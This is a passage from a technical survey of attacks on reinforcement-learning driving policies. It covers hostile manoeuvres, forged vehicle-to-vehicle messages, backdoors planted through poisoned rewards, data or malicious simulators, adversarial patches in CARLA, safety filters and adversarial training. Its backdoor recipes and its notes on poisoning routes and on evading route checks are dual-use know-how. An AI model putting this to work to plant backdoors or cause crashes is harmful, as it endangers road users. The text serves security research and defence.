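A person may be unable to carry out the attack even if every manoeuvre is within physical limits. Nie and colleagues score each candidate manoeuvre against the victim's future path, which a real attacker can only guess. The path is easy to guess when the victim is following a straight lane but much harder at a junction.

Timing is another problem, because the CARS driver acts ten times per second, whereas a person may take a second to respond. If one car is 3 metres per second faster than the other, a one-second delay shifts their relative position by 3 metres. A planned 8-metre gap could become 5 or 11 metres, which could change whether the victim can stop.

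Some simulated attacks also need more than one car. The attack by Xiao and colleagues can switch control to whichever nearby vehicle poses the greatest threat, and it did so in 12–16% of runs. On a real road, an attacker would need an accomplice in every vehicle that might take over, and they would all have to keep pace with the victim without attracting attention.

An attacker who only wants a collision can ignore most of this and cut in front of the victim and brake, which requires no model of the victim. Insurance fraudsters have long done the same to human drivers. This maneuver does not meet the last of the six conditions for an attack on RL, because it does not depend on how the victim was trained. People also stop driverless cars by standing in front of them.

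An attack that exploits the policy itself might instead have the hostile car drift within its own lane in a way that a human would ignore but that makes the policy swerve. To find such a movement, an attacker would probably need many simulated trials against the target policy or a good surrogate. Those trials are far easier to arrange for openpilot than for a Waymo taxi. The attacker would then have to reproduce the movement by hand, although training the attack with random delays and steering errors could help it tolerate small driving errors.

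Tests of the CARS driver give some reason to think that hostile manoeuvres transfer between planners. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the victim's planner with two others, without retraining CARS, the share of avoidable crashes stayed at 87.8% and 86.0%. But these figures don't show that CARS caused as many crashes as before, and all three planners were trained to imitate recorded traffic. All the driving experiments described here took place in simulation, so they didn't test whether a human attacker could repeat a learned manoeuvre against a real RL-driven car.

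If someone has tampered with the victim's training, a nearby car's movements can also serve as the trigger for a planted fault.

### False messages in cooperative driving

In cooperative driving, vehicles send each other their positions and next moves by radio. Demontis and colleagues describe its use for driving in close groups called platoons, merging onto a highway, and deciding which vehicle crosses a junction first. An RL policy can learn these tasks together with other policies that share its goal.

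Messages between cars can shorten the safe following distance. Suppose the front car in a platoon sends a message when it brakes, and the car behind responds within 0.1 seconds. At 20 metres per second, with equal brakes, the follower needs a gap of 2 metres, so a platoon might drive with gaps of 5 metres. If the front car brakes without sending the message, the follower has to rely on its own sensors, and with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds it needs 10 metres. A missing or false message can therefore make a crash unavoidable at a distance that would otherwise be safe.

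False messages also give an attacker something closer to the exact control that many RL attacks assume than sensor spoofing does. A LiDAR spoofer struggles to give a ghost vehicle a steady speed, but a false message can contain any position and speed the sender chooses. If the SUMO drivers had received their data about other cars by radio, one nearby car sending false data could have set four of the 26 numbers in each driver's input. The attacker would still need the policy or a surrogate to work out which values would do the most damage.

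The victim can check a message against its own sensor data, so a car that claims to be 10 metres from where the LiDAR detects it is easy to catch. But messages are most useful when the sender is hidden behind a lorry or a building, and then the victim has nothing to check them against. Some systems also share processed sensor data, so that one car can use another's view. Researchers have shown that a malicious participant can make the receiving car's perception worse than if it used only its own sensors, or delay it by sending data that takes too long to process.

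An attacker can disrupt cooperative policies without sending false messages. The survey by Demontis and colleagues lists two attacks on these policies, both by Alzubaidi, Al-Sumaiti and Khonji (2025), in which a hostile RL agent among the cooperating vehicles causes collisions or slows the traffic. The attacker doesn't know the other policies' internals and acts through the shared environment, without altering the other vehicles' observations. The survey gives no collision rates for either attack. As described there, both resemble hostile driving more than forged data, so checking messages alone wouldn't stop them.

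The defence in *Robust Multi‐Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self‐Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) has the same limit. It trains cooperating policies to withstand the worst changes to their observations. That could help when a vehicle reports a slightly false position, but it doesn't address a partner vehicle that really brakes, because the observation is then correct.

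Drivers may also send false messages to shorten their trips. In the attack by Qu and colleagues, colluding vehicles deceive RL-controlled traffic lights by reporting themselves several times to get more green time. Many more people would have this motive than would want to cause a crash.

### Who can send a message that other cars accept

The main systems in the United States and Europe require a digital signature on each safety message. A certificate authority issues certificates to approved devices, and receivers reject messages without a valid certificate. Someone with only a radio transmitter can still jam the channel but can't easily impersonate a car.

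A valid signature proves that an approved device sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the contents are true. An attacker could send false messages with valid signatures from their own car by taking control of its communication unit or feeding that unit a false position. Spoofing a satellite navigation receiver is much easier in the attacker's own car than in a victim's moving car, because the equipment can stay beside the antenna.

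Protecting drivers' privacy creates another opening for attackers. If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few receivers could track it, so cars hold several short-lived certificates and switch between them. An attacker who controls the communication unit may be able to use several at once and appear as several vehicles, as in the traffic-light attack. Receivers can look for impossible movements or for two cars in the same place. The authority can also revoke certificates after enough reports, but a few seconds of false data may be enough to cause a crash.

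The main obstacle to such an attack in 2026 is that few cars would act on a false message, which is more likely to cause an unnecessary warning than to change how an RL-driven car drives. Volkswagen has built direct communication between vehicles into several European models, starting with the eighth-generation Golf, but mainly to warn the driver about hazards. US regulators proposed in 2017 to require the technology in new cars and withdrew the proposal in 2023. Most cars on the road neither send nor receive these messages, and Waymo and Tesla don't include them when they describe the inputs to their driving systems.

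## Tampering with training

An attacker who can influence a policy's training can create a weakness instead of searching for one in the finished policy. They choose a trigger that is easy to produce on a road, such as a nearby car changing lanes twice, and train the policy to respond badly to it. They can then exploit the weakness on the road without access to the policy's weights or live sensor data. But they have to tamper with the training before the policy goes into cars, which they can't do from the roadside.

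### Wrong rewards and hidden triggers

Reward poisoning teaches a policy to drive badly wherever the altered rewards apply. In the Duckietown simulator, false rewards taught an agent to drive in the wrong direction, which anyone watching would notice. A smaller change could be harder to spot. Lu and colleagues' planner loses reward when it comes within 1 metre of another vehicle. Changing that 1 to 0.5 in the reward code would look like a typing error, but the planner would then lose no reward for passing a parked car at 60 centimetres.

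A backdoor's trigger keeps it hidden in normal driving and also makes it easier to plant. Suppose a car approaches a queue, where braking is worth 5 points on average and accelerating is worth 3. An attacker who can alter only 5% of the recorded accelerations, chosen at random, must add 2 / 0.05 = 40 points to the reward in each before accelerating looks as good as braking, and rewards that large would stand out. If every altered record also contains the trigger, the network can learn a separate value for triggered situations. Adding just over 2 points to each is then enough to make accelerating look better than braking when the trigger is present, while accelerating without the trigger is still worth 3.

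### How a backdoor enters RL training

RL training uses transitions, which are records of an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. The attacker usually plants a backdoor in three steps:

1. Choose a small share of the transitions.
2. Insert the trigger into their observations.
3. Make the target action look right, either by rewarding it or by imposing it, for example by overwriting the recorded action.

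Training on the remaining clean transitions keeps the policy's normal driving intact.

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) directly specified the harmful actions that a trigger should produce. Their target was an RL controller for one automated car on a 230-metre ring road in the SUMO simulator, trained to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the jams that form in dense traffic for no visible reason. They retrained its network on 80,000 ordinary observations, each paired with the controller's own response, and 800 triggered observations paired with harmful responses. The trigger was a combination of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, with values close to those of ordinary traffic.

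One backdoor made the car brake at 2.1 m/s² where the original controller would have accelerated slightly, and the jams returned. The other was meant for insurance fraud. The attacker's car slowed to about 2 m/s just ahead of the victim, and the victim accelerated into it in all 20 runs. In one run, the gap was 2.17 metres and the victim was 1.76 m/s faster. The original controller braked at 2.98 m/s² in the same situation, so it needed 1.76² / (2 × 2.98) = 0.52 metres to match the other car's speed. The backdoor therefore caused the crash, though the cars' speeds differed by only about 9 km/h at impact. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the original.

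A combination of two speeds and a gap can also occur by chance. In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) used a sequence of manoeuvres as the trigger instead. In one version, the attacker's car pulls in front of the victim on a highway, cruises briefly, then returns to its old lane and slows down. When the sequence ends, the training program replaces the normal reward for a limited number of steps. A crash normally subtracts 1.2 points, but the replacement reward adds 2.5 points for a crash and up to 0.4 per step for closing in on the vehicle ahead.

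In the highway-env simulator, the trigger led to a crash in every highway and overtaking test and in 98.5% of roundabout tests, after 1.8 to 4.4 seconds on average. Without the trigger, the policy's reward was within 3.1% of a clean policy's. The clean policy already crashed in 20% of roundabout runs, so the trigger's effect there is smaller than the 98.5% crash rate alone would suggest.

The backdoor depended on the victim policy's memory of earlier observations. A policy without this memory crashed after only 4% to 5% of the highway triggers, so the manoeuvres themselves were rarely dangerous. But memory also helped the clean policy drive better. Tesla's cars keep 30 seconds of history, which is more than enough to recognise such a sequence of manoeuvres.

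Both studies give the attacker control of the training process. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker less control. The attacker can change the recorded actions and rewards but not the training program. The victims learn by offline RL, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives and never tries out new actions. In one example, the victim suddenly turns left when two cars overtake it at the same time. The researchers found that a poisoned agent could also react to a single overtaking car, which would soon expose the backdoor in ordinary traffic, so they added recordings of similar manoeuvres with correct responses. They tested the attack on five offline RL driving agents in the MetaDrive simulator.

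*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker needs no access to the rewards. The attacker publishes a simulator, and the victim trains a policy in it. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo only receive an action and return the next state, while the user's code computes the reward. The malicious simulator occasionally adds a trigger to the state. If the agent then chooses any action other than the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones, which earn little reward in almost any task. If the agent chooses the target action, the simulator carries out a sensible action instead.

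Suppose that sensible driving at a junction is worth 10 points and random driving is worth 4. When the trigger is present, the target action, accelerating into the junction, earns 10 and every other action earns about 4, so the agent learns to accelerate. On a real road, nothing replaces the acceleration with a safer action. Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated this at a model intersection with TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots. The triggered robot accelerated and hit another robot. They call this the first transfer of an RL backdoor to real robots.

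### The TurtleBot3 experiment

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares four backdoor attacks on a real TurtleBot3 with a camera and a LiDAR. The trigger is a printed pattern on the floor, so the attacker can change the camera image but not the LiDAR readings. The pattern relies on a response planted in training, whereas the printed patches described earlier mislead normally trained policies.

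The policy receives an 84 × 84 pixel colour image and 36 LiDAR distances, and outputs a speed and a turning rate. Its task is to reach a goal indoors without hitting stationary obstacles. All training took place in the Gazebo simulator, and all reported tests used the physical robot.

The researchers' own attack, DGBA, starts from a clean policy and fine-tunes it for 200 rounds. In each round, the simulated robot records 2,048 transitions, and the program calculates the advantage of each one:

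A = R − V(o)

R is the estimated return after the robot's action, and V(o) is the return expected from observation o. In each round, the program selects the 5% of transitions (102) with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because they influence learning the most. It pastes a 16 × 16 pixel pattern, which covers 3.6% of the picture, into the lower part of each selected image and does not change the LiDAR data. It then adjusts the policy towards a target command (turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop). Ordinary training on the clean transitions continues at the same time.

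A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, generates a new pattern for each image, and the program also varies the pattern's brightness, contrast and size. After training, the attacker prints one of these patterns and puts it on the floor.

In the table, attack success is the share of trials in which the robot carried out the target behaviour after seeing the pattern. Clean success is the share of trials without the pattern in which the robot reached the goal and did not collide with anything. TRPO is an RL algorithm related to PPO.

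| Attack | PPO, attack success | PPO, clean success | TRPO, attack success | TRPO, clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

TrojDRL inserts triggers and changes rewards, BadRL does this only at influential moments, and SleeperNets alters complete recordings before the policy learns from them. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results of these older methods mainly to fixed triggers. The same pattern on the floor coincides with different LiDAR readings depending on where the robot is. For example, if the pattern adds 1 point to the policy's preference for turning right, but nearby walls subtract from 0 to 2 points, the pattern outweighs the walls' effect in only half of the positions.

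The experiments support part of this explanation. DGBA's success against PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when it used one fixed pattern. But a fixed pattern also appears with many different LiDAR readings during training, so the policy could learn to ignore the readings whenever the pattern is present. The variety may have helped mainly because a real camera never records a print exactly as it looked in the simulator. Even with generated patterns, success fell to 56.7% without the changes in brightness, size and so on. No test held the LiDAR readings constant to separate the two causes. BadRL's fixed pattern also did better than DGBA's, so other differences between the methods must matter too. One is the choice of transitions, since DGBA's success fell to 51.6% when it poisoned random ones.

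Poisoning 15% of the transitions raised DGBA's success to 89.4%, but clean success fell to 81.6%, which might lead an engineer to investigate.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so the uncertainty of these percentages is unknown. They also don't say how often a clean policy turned right or drove straight ahead when the pattern was on the floor. They describe an attacker who can only alter a little training data, but DGBA calculates advantages during training and updates the policy directly, which someone who could only edit stored recordings couldn't do.

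The robot moves very differently from a car. Its top speed is 0.22 metres per second (0.8 km/h), so it moves about 1 centimetre between camera images and the pattern stays in nearly the same part of the picture for many images. DGBA always pasted the pattern in the same place. A car that travels at 15 metres per second and records 36 images per second moves 42 centimetres between images, so a mark on the road would soon leave that place, and the attacker would have to train with it in many positions. The robot's target turn is about 100 degrees per second, whereas ordinary tyres limit a car travelling at 15 metres per second to about 27. The experiment does show that a backdoor planted in a simulator can still work with a real camera on a real floor, which matters for any company that trains in simulation.

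### Who can change what a policy learns from

Planting a backdoor requires write access to some part of the training. The table shows who would normally have that access at a self-driving car company.

| Part of the training | Who can change it | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | A few engineers | Poison rewards, or reward a target action after a trigger |
| Training program | Engineers, authors of imported software | Any of the attacks above |
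| Simulator | Its developers, authors of imported software | Punish every response to a trigger except the target action |
| Recorded driving | Data staff, contractors, indirectly other drivers | Plant a backdoor in offline RL or imitation learning |
| Pre-trained network | Its publisher, suppliers of its training data | Make a triggered scene look like a different one |

An insider with access to the reward code could tamper with training most easily, but colleagues may review each change, and the company's records show who made it. A contractor would have the same access if a company outsourced all its training, as Yu and Liu assume. Such outsourcing seems unlikely for Waymo or Tesla, which treat training as a core part of their business, but more plausible for a small manufacturer.

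Outsiders can reach a training system through the third-party software it uses. In December 2022, a malicious package replaced a component of PyTorch, a library that researchers often use to write RL policies. The package copied files from the computers of people who installed preview versions of PyTorch. In December 2024, attackers added a program that mined cryptocurrency to releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for detecting objects in images. Another attacker spent about two years gaining the trust of the volunteer behind XZ Utils, a compression tool, and then added a backdoor to it. An engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

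None of these attackers is known to have altered a driving policy, but the cases show that malicious software sometimes reaches developers' computers. That weakens one reason Rathbun and colleagues give for considering earlier RL backdoors unrealistic, which is that they require malicious software with access to the training computer's memory. An attacker using such software would still have to find and understand a company's private training code. A malicious simulator avoids this problem because it works without knowledge of the task or its reward. But large companies mostly use their own simulators, so a poisoned public one is a greater danger to university groups and small firms.

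Public models carry a similar risk. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. They could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded them, which is different from a backdoor in the weights. In 2023, Mithril Security demonstrated tampering with the weights by editing an open language model to give one false answer and uploading it under a name that resembled the original publisher's. A company that built a driving policy on a tampered vision network could import a trigger in the same way, although the attacker couldn't easily control how the finished policy responded to it.

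Recorded driving data is the part of training that the most people can access. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could work for an annotation firm, and note that Scale AI is credited with labelling the public driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet. But annotators normally mark vehicles and lanes. The recorded steering comes from the car, and the developer's code computes the reward, so an annotator would need unusual permissions to change either.

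A customer whose car contributes recordings can add a trigger and a wrong response to the training data by driving. Suppose a company uses a million clips and the attacker needs 1% of them, about the share in the ring-road study. Ten cars, each supplying ten accepted clips a day, would take 100 days to provide those 10,000 clips. A company that selects examples of good driving would reject most clips in which the driver swerves for no reason, and a later RL stage could penalise the swerve. But the attacker might need fewer clips. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. It isn't known whether the same holds for driving policies.

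### Finding and removing a trigger

Ordinary test drives are unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If it occurs by chance once in 10 million miles, a million miles of testing has about a 10% chance of encountering it. Average performance reveals little either, as the nearly identical rewards on the ring road show.

Two methods of detecting poisoned records, spectral signatures and activation clustering, failed in both of the older driving studies. The first flags records that produce unusual signals inside the network, and the second sorts those signals into two groups, one of which should contain the poisoned records. Wang and colleagues found that poisoned and genuine records overlapped under both methods, as did Yu and Liu, who tested 494 poisoned records among 24,000. Yu and Liu argue that the methods suit image classifiers, where one altered picture leads to one wrong label, but not attacks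 whose trigger and response are spread over several steps. A company might also be unable to use either method, because both need examples of the trigger, and a supplier who delivers a finished model can keep the poisoned records.

A malicious simulator should be easier to catch. When it replaces the agent's commands with random ones, the simulated car can turn left after a command to turn right. A program that compares commands with movements could detect this, if developers consider that the simulator may be malicious and don't dismiss the mismatches as bugs. Training a second policy in a different simulator and comparing the two policies might also help.

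Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor unless the company reuses the simulator, records or imported software that introduced it. Demontis and colleagues note that manufacturers may update mature policies periodically, and such updates often start from the existing weights. If the new data never contain the trigger, training does not directly correct the response to it, although the response may still weaken as other weights change.

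Retraining is more likely to remove a backdoor triggered by traffic than one triggered by a printed pattern. A simulator with realistic traffic will eventually place a slow car just ahead of the policy's car, and the true reward will then penalise accelerating into it. The simulator will almost never generate the attacker's pattern on the road.

Distilling a large "teacher" network into a smaller "student" may also remove a backdoor, just as the copies in the policy-stealing experiments lost the unusual responses planted in the originals. A student network running in a Waymo car could therefore lack a backdoor planted in its teacher, unless the examples used to train the student contained the trigger.

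## Whether a misled policy makes the car crash

A misled policy may output a wrong steering angle, but other software can still change that command before it reaches the wheels, and the policy can correct its steering when the next image arrives. Testing the fifth of the six conditions, that a wrong output leads to harm, therefore requires following the error through the whole vehicle. Shen and colleagues found that 16 of the 63 works they compared (25%) did this, while more than 90% measured the effect on a single component. They attribute the difference to effort, because component tests need neither a vehicle nor a driving simulation.

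### From one wrong frame to a lane departure

Suppose a roadside pattern adds a constant sideways acceleration of 0.43 m/s² to the policy's normal steering. In the earlier lane example, that put an uncorrected car over the line in 2 seconds. If the policy still detects the lane markings and steers back at 1 m/s² for every metre the car is off centre, the push and the correction balance at 0.43 metres. The car then drives that far to one side but stays within its 0.85 metres of free space.

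A test on recorded images can't distinguish a harmless steering error from one that makes the car leave its lane. The recorded car is always near the centre of the lane, so the images never show the drift that would trigger a correction.

A stronger pattern might override the policy completely while it is in view. Even then, the attack doesn't have to last until the car reaches the line, because the car is still moving sideways when the pattern disappears. If the policy then corrects at 1 m/s², an attack of t seconds moves the car sideways by a total of

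½ × 0.43t² + (0.43t)² / (2 × 1)

The first term is the drift during the attack, and the second is the drift while the policy straightens the car. A one-second attack produces a total drift of 0.31 metres, and the car stays in its lane. An attack of about 1.7 seconds produces 0.85 metres, so the last 0.3 seconds of the original two-second attack are unnecessary.

This assumes that the policy can recover, which is more likely if it learned through RL than if it only copied well-centred driving.

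Errors in detecting objects can also disappear before they affect the car's movement. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time, yet had no effect on a full system with tracking, planning and control. A tracker can easily bridge a gap of fewer than 30 frames, which is less than a second of video at 36 frames per second. If a detector misses a sign in 70% of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing it in 30 particular frames in a row is about 1 in 44,000. Real misses tend to come in runs, so tracking protects the car less than this figure suggests. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that the effect of such an attack depends on the chain of components the error spreads through.

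### Other sensors, emergency brakes and safety filters

Sensor fusion can reduce an error before it reaches the planner. A common method gives each sensor's estimate a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. Suppose a painted line makes the camera software place the lane centre 60 centimetres too far left, with an expected error of 30 centimetres. LiDAR and a map together put the centre in the right place, with an expected error of 10 centimetres. The camera gets a tenth of the weight, so the combined estimate is wrong by 6 centimetres.

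But an attack may also make the camera software underestimate its own error. If the expected error falls to 5 centimetres, the camera gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is wrong by 48 centimetres. Networks that fuse raw sensor data learn their own weighting, which may rely on the camera more than an engineer would choose.

Automatic emergency braking works later in the process, and in many cars it is separate from the software that steers. Suppose it starts one second before an expected collision and brakes at 8 m/s². A car at 15 m/s is then 15 metres from a stationary obstacle and needs about 14 metres to stop, so it just avoids a crash.

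If a misled policy has instead steered the car into the path of an oncoming vehicle at the same speed, the two are 30 metres apart when braking starts. They collide about 1.2 seconds later, at a combined speed of 20.5 metres per second instead of 30. Emergency braking makes this crash less severe but doesn't prevent it. It also doesn't keep a car in its lane, and many systems let a driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. The designers of a self-driving car have to decide whether the policy can cancel it too.

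A safety filter can intervene earlier by changing commands that would bring the car too close to danger. The Waterloo thesis *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* presents one for adaptive cruise control, where an RL agent keeps its distance from the car ahead, along with an attack that makes the agent overconfident in dangerous situations. The filter supervises the throttle and brake, gently adjusting unsafe commands instead of replacing them. Each adjustment during training reduces the agent's reward, so the agent also learns to avoid unsafe commands.

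The filter is a control barrier function. In a simple version, h is the gap to the car ahead minus a safe gap of Tv, where v is the car's speed and T a following time. The filter keeps h from falling too quickly by limiting the acceleration a:

a ≤ (v_ahead − v + αh) / T

α determines how early the filter intervenes. Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second, 35 metres behind a car travelling at 15, with T = 1.5 seconds and α = 0.5 per second. Then h is 5 metres and the limit is −1.7 m/s², so the car has to brake even if the policy commands acceleration. If a false sensor reading makes the gap look like 50 metres, the limit rises to +3.3 m/s² and the filter lets the car accelerate. The filter therefore protects the car against a bad decision by the policy, but it protects against false sensor data only if its measurement of the gap comes from a source the attacker hasn't interfered with.

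### Three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how such safeguards affect an attack. The researchers attacked three complete driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, without changing the agents' models or code.

NEAT and TCP both learned by imitation, although the expert that TCP copied was itself an RL agent with access to exact information from the simulator. Rails comes closest to an RL driver. Its developers used recorded drives to calculate the long-term value of each possible action, assuming that other traffic wouldn't react to the car, and then trained a camera-based policy on those values.

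The agents also turn model outputs into movement differently. NEAT and TCP predict waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through. A controller then calculates the steering from the error e between the desired and current direction:

u = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D de/dt

The three terms respond to the current error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS point on the planned route, both agents ignore them and steer towards the GPS point. The Rails model receives general instructions such as "turn right" but no GPS route points, and it outputs steering, throttle and brake commands directly.

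Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights of the vision model but not the rest of the agent, and can't alter the GPS or LiDAR data. They drove each agent through the chosen location several times, recorded its camera images, and computed patches that would work across all of them. The stopping attack used one patch, and the steering attack used two larger ones. Both test locations were in Town 2, an urban map, and all three agents normally drove through them without infractions.

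To stop an agent that predicts waypoints, the patch has to pull all the waypoints towards the car. If waypoints half a second apart are 2.5 metres from each other, the controller aims for 5 metres per second. If they are 10 centimetres from each other, it aims for 0.2 metres per second. On a straight road, the stopping patch brought all three agents to a halt, so none completed the route. Wong and colleagues repeated the TCP test three times with the same result. A patch of random noise didn't stop the TCP agent, and neither did a patch computed without allowing for colour, light and camera resolution.

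The steering patches were meant to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and to make it drive straight on at a right-hand bend. They changed the predicted direction but not the car's course.

| Agent | Training | Stopping patch | Steering patches | Steering patches, route rule disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Imitation of an RL expert | Car stopped | Wrong path predicted, car stayed on course | Car left its lane |
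| NEAT | Imitation | Car stopped | Wrong path predicted, car stayed on course | Car stayed on course |
| Rails | RL on recorded drives | Car stopped | Not reported | Not reported |

The route rule protected TCP, because the same patches worked once the researchers disabled it. They calculate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2, but it may not protect the car in the remaining locations.

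The explanation for NEAT's result is less certain. With the rule disabled, the patches still made the model predict a weaker right turn, but the car turned normally, and Wong and colleagues suspect the controller was the reason. In another test, they replaced the model's prediction with a constant wrong direction. The car stayed in its lane when the rule was active, but left it when the rule was disabled because the controller passed the error on. The controller therefore doesn't block wrong directions in general, and the patches probably produced an error too small or too brief to change the turn.

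Stopping the car may have been easier because the route rule checks the direction of the waypoints, not the distance between them. Most other safeguards are designed to slow a car down. Emergency braking won't restart a car that has stopped for no reason, and neither will a following-distance filter. A stationary car is usually less dangerous than one in the opposite lane, though on a fast road the driver behind may not stop in time.

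### Cars with fewer checks

The best evidence that safeguards stop steering attacks comes from two agents that learned by imitation and have a route rule that checks their waypoints. Wong and colleagues report no steering attack on Rails, the agent whose training most resembles RL. Rails has no waypoints for such a rule to check, so a patch that misled its steering might have affected the car immediately.

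Older experiments give some support for this. Boloor and colleagues used painted lines to attack CARLA models that output driving commands directly, and both the imitation-learning driver and the RL driver left their lanes. Wong and colleagues point out that those models were built for an older version of CARLA and that newer agents combine their networks with controllers and rules. The older and newer agents also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

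A safeguard can also fail against a different attack on the same kind of model. Sun and colleagues steered versions of TCP using a screen on an attack vehicle. The screen stayed in view and changed with the car's response, whereas Wong's patches were fixed and the car drove past them. The code around the two sets of models may also have differed.

Larger end-to-end models are vulnerable in closed loop too. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports attacks on two models from Nvidia's Alpamayo family, which plan a path and explain their decisions in words. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of closed-loop tests on Alpamayo 1 and 48% on Alpamayo 1.5. An attack counted as successful if it manipulated the path, and *ReasonBreak* analyses the danger separately. In some runs the car drove into the wrong lane or off the road even without an attack, and the attacks made this happen sooner. These versions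 may not have been trained with the RL stage that Nvidia describes for Alpamayo-R1.

These results are difficult to apply to commercial cars because the companies disclose little about what the car does with the network's output. Waymo has its trajectory checks, but Tesla hasn't explained what could overrule its network's steering and acceleration. If nothing can, the policy's ability to recover matters much more than it did in TCP.

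### What simulators leave out

Wong and colleagues' patches kept the same colours in any light, unlike printed ones. CARLA's daylight bleached the patches' colours, and the researchers couldn't model the effect well enough, so they switched off the lighting on the patches. They varied the colours by up to 10% and added blur while computing the patches, but a real print can lose most of its brightness when it passes from sunlight into shade. Automatic exposure compensates for only some of this loss, so attacks meant to stop the car would probably be less reliable on a real road.

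The study may also underestimate the attacks. The attacker didn't know the route rule, so the patches were not designed to avoid triggering it. If the rule allowed the waypoints to point up to 10 degrees away from the next GPS point, an attacker who kept the error at 5 degrees would move a car travelling at 15 metres per second sideways by 1.3 metres in one second without triggering the rule. Wong and colleagues recommend that future threat models include what the attacker knows about rules and controllers. They also tried only two locations, whereas an attacker could choose the worst place in a city.

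The route rule is probably more useful in CARLA than on a road, because its protection depends on knowing the car's position and route accurately. An attacker who can spoof the position could use the rule to steer the car wrongly.

SUMO leaves out much more than CARLA. In the left-turn experiments, the RL driver receives exact numbers and directly sets the car's acceleration, with no perception system, controller or emergency brake that could reduce the effect of an attack. Attacks therefore look stronger than they would on a car with those parts. But the simulated car also has advantages over a real one. For example, its brakes respond as commanded on a dry road, and it never has a dirty lens or a worn tyre when the attack begins.

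Physical details missing from a simulator can make a real attack either less or more effective than the simulated one, so simulator results are not simply an upper limit. For example, if a real camera, computer and steering motor take 0.3 seconds longer to respond than the simulation assumes, an attack that depends on exact timing may come too late. But a policy that has to recover also loses 0.3 seconds, and a car drifting sideways at 0.7 metres per second moves another 21 centimetres in that time.

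Wong and colleagues name Apollo, Autoware and PASS as more realistic platforms, but researchers who use them have to assemble their own vehicle and driving system, so their results are harder to compare. The CARLA Leaderboard makes it easy to test many agents in the same way. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* argues for closed-loop tests on physical hardware, where at least the delays and the camera are real.

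### Training a policy against an adversary

The safeguards so far leave the policy as it is. Adversarial training instead tries to make it resist altered observations, by letting an adversary interfere while the policy learns. In the basic form, the policy π maximises the return that remains after the adversary has chosen the worst permitted change δ:

max over π, min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

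*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes how adversarial training can go wrong. A policy that trains against a fixed adversary may learn to resist only that adversary. If both keep learning, training can become unstable, or the policy may forget how to handle earlier attacks. Training against a mix of adversaries helps. The policy learns little from small changes, and large ones can make the task impossible.

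Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a driver with a method called IGCARL. The left turn in SUMO, the kind of observation and the adversary's collision-only reward are much the same as in *Less is More*. The adversary learns to plan a series of changes over many steps.

Two constraints limit what the driver can learn from these attacks. The first applies when observations are unaltered, and keeps the driver away from actions that the adversary's network rates as likely to end in a collision. The second limits how much the driver's response changes when an observation o is altered to o′, measured as the average of ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖². Training increases the penalty for whichever constraint the driver violates.

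*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* presents a related method, CARRL, to defend against an adversary that can interfere at most five times in an episode of up to 30 steps. Because so few attacks give the driving agent little to learn from, CARRL stores the attacked steps separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also applies its own consistency constraint only to those steps.

The table gives collision rates in both studies. PPO had no special protection, and DARRL is an earlier method trained against altered observations.

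| Study | Largest change ε | PPO | DARRL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | No attack | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| IGCARL | 0.01 | 58.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| IGCARL | 0.03 | 96.5% | 42.8% | 25.5% |
| IGCARL | 0.05 | 99.0% | 31.8% | 12.8% |
| CARRL | No attack | 0% | 18.3% | 0% |
| CARRL | 0.03 | 82.2% | 51.8% | 3.7% |
| CARRL | 0.05 | 87.3% | 57.8% | 4.4% |
| CARRL | 0.07 | 90.0% | 65.2% | 38.7% |

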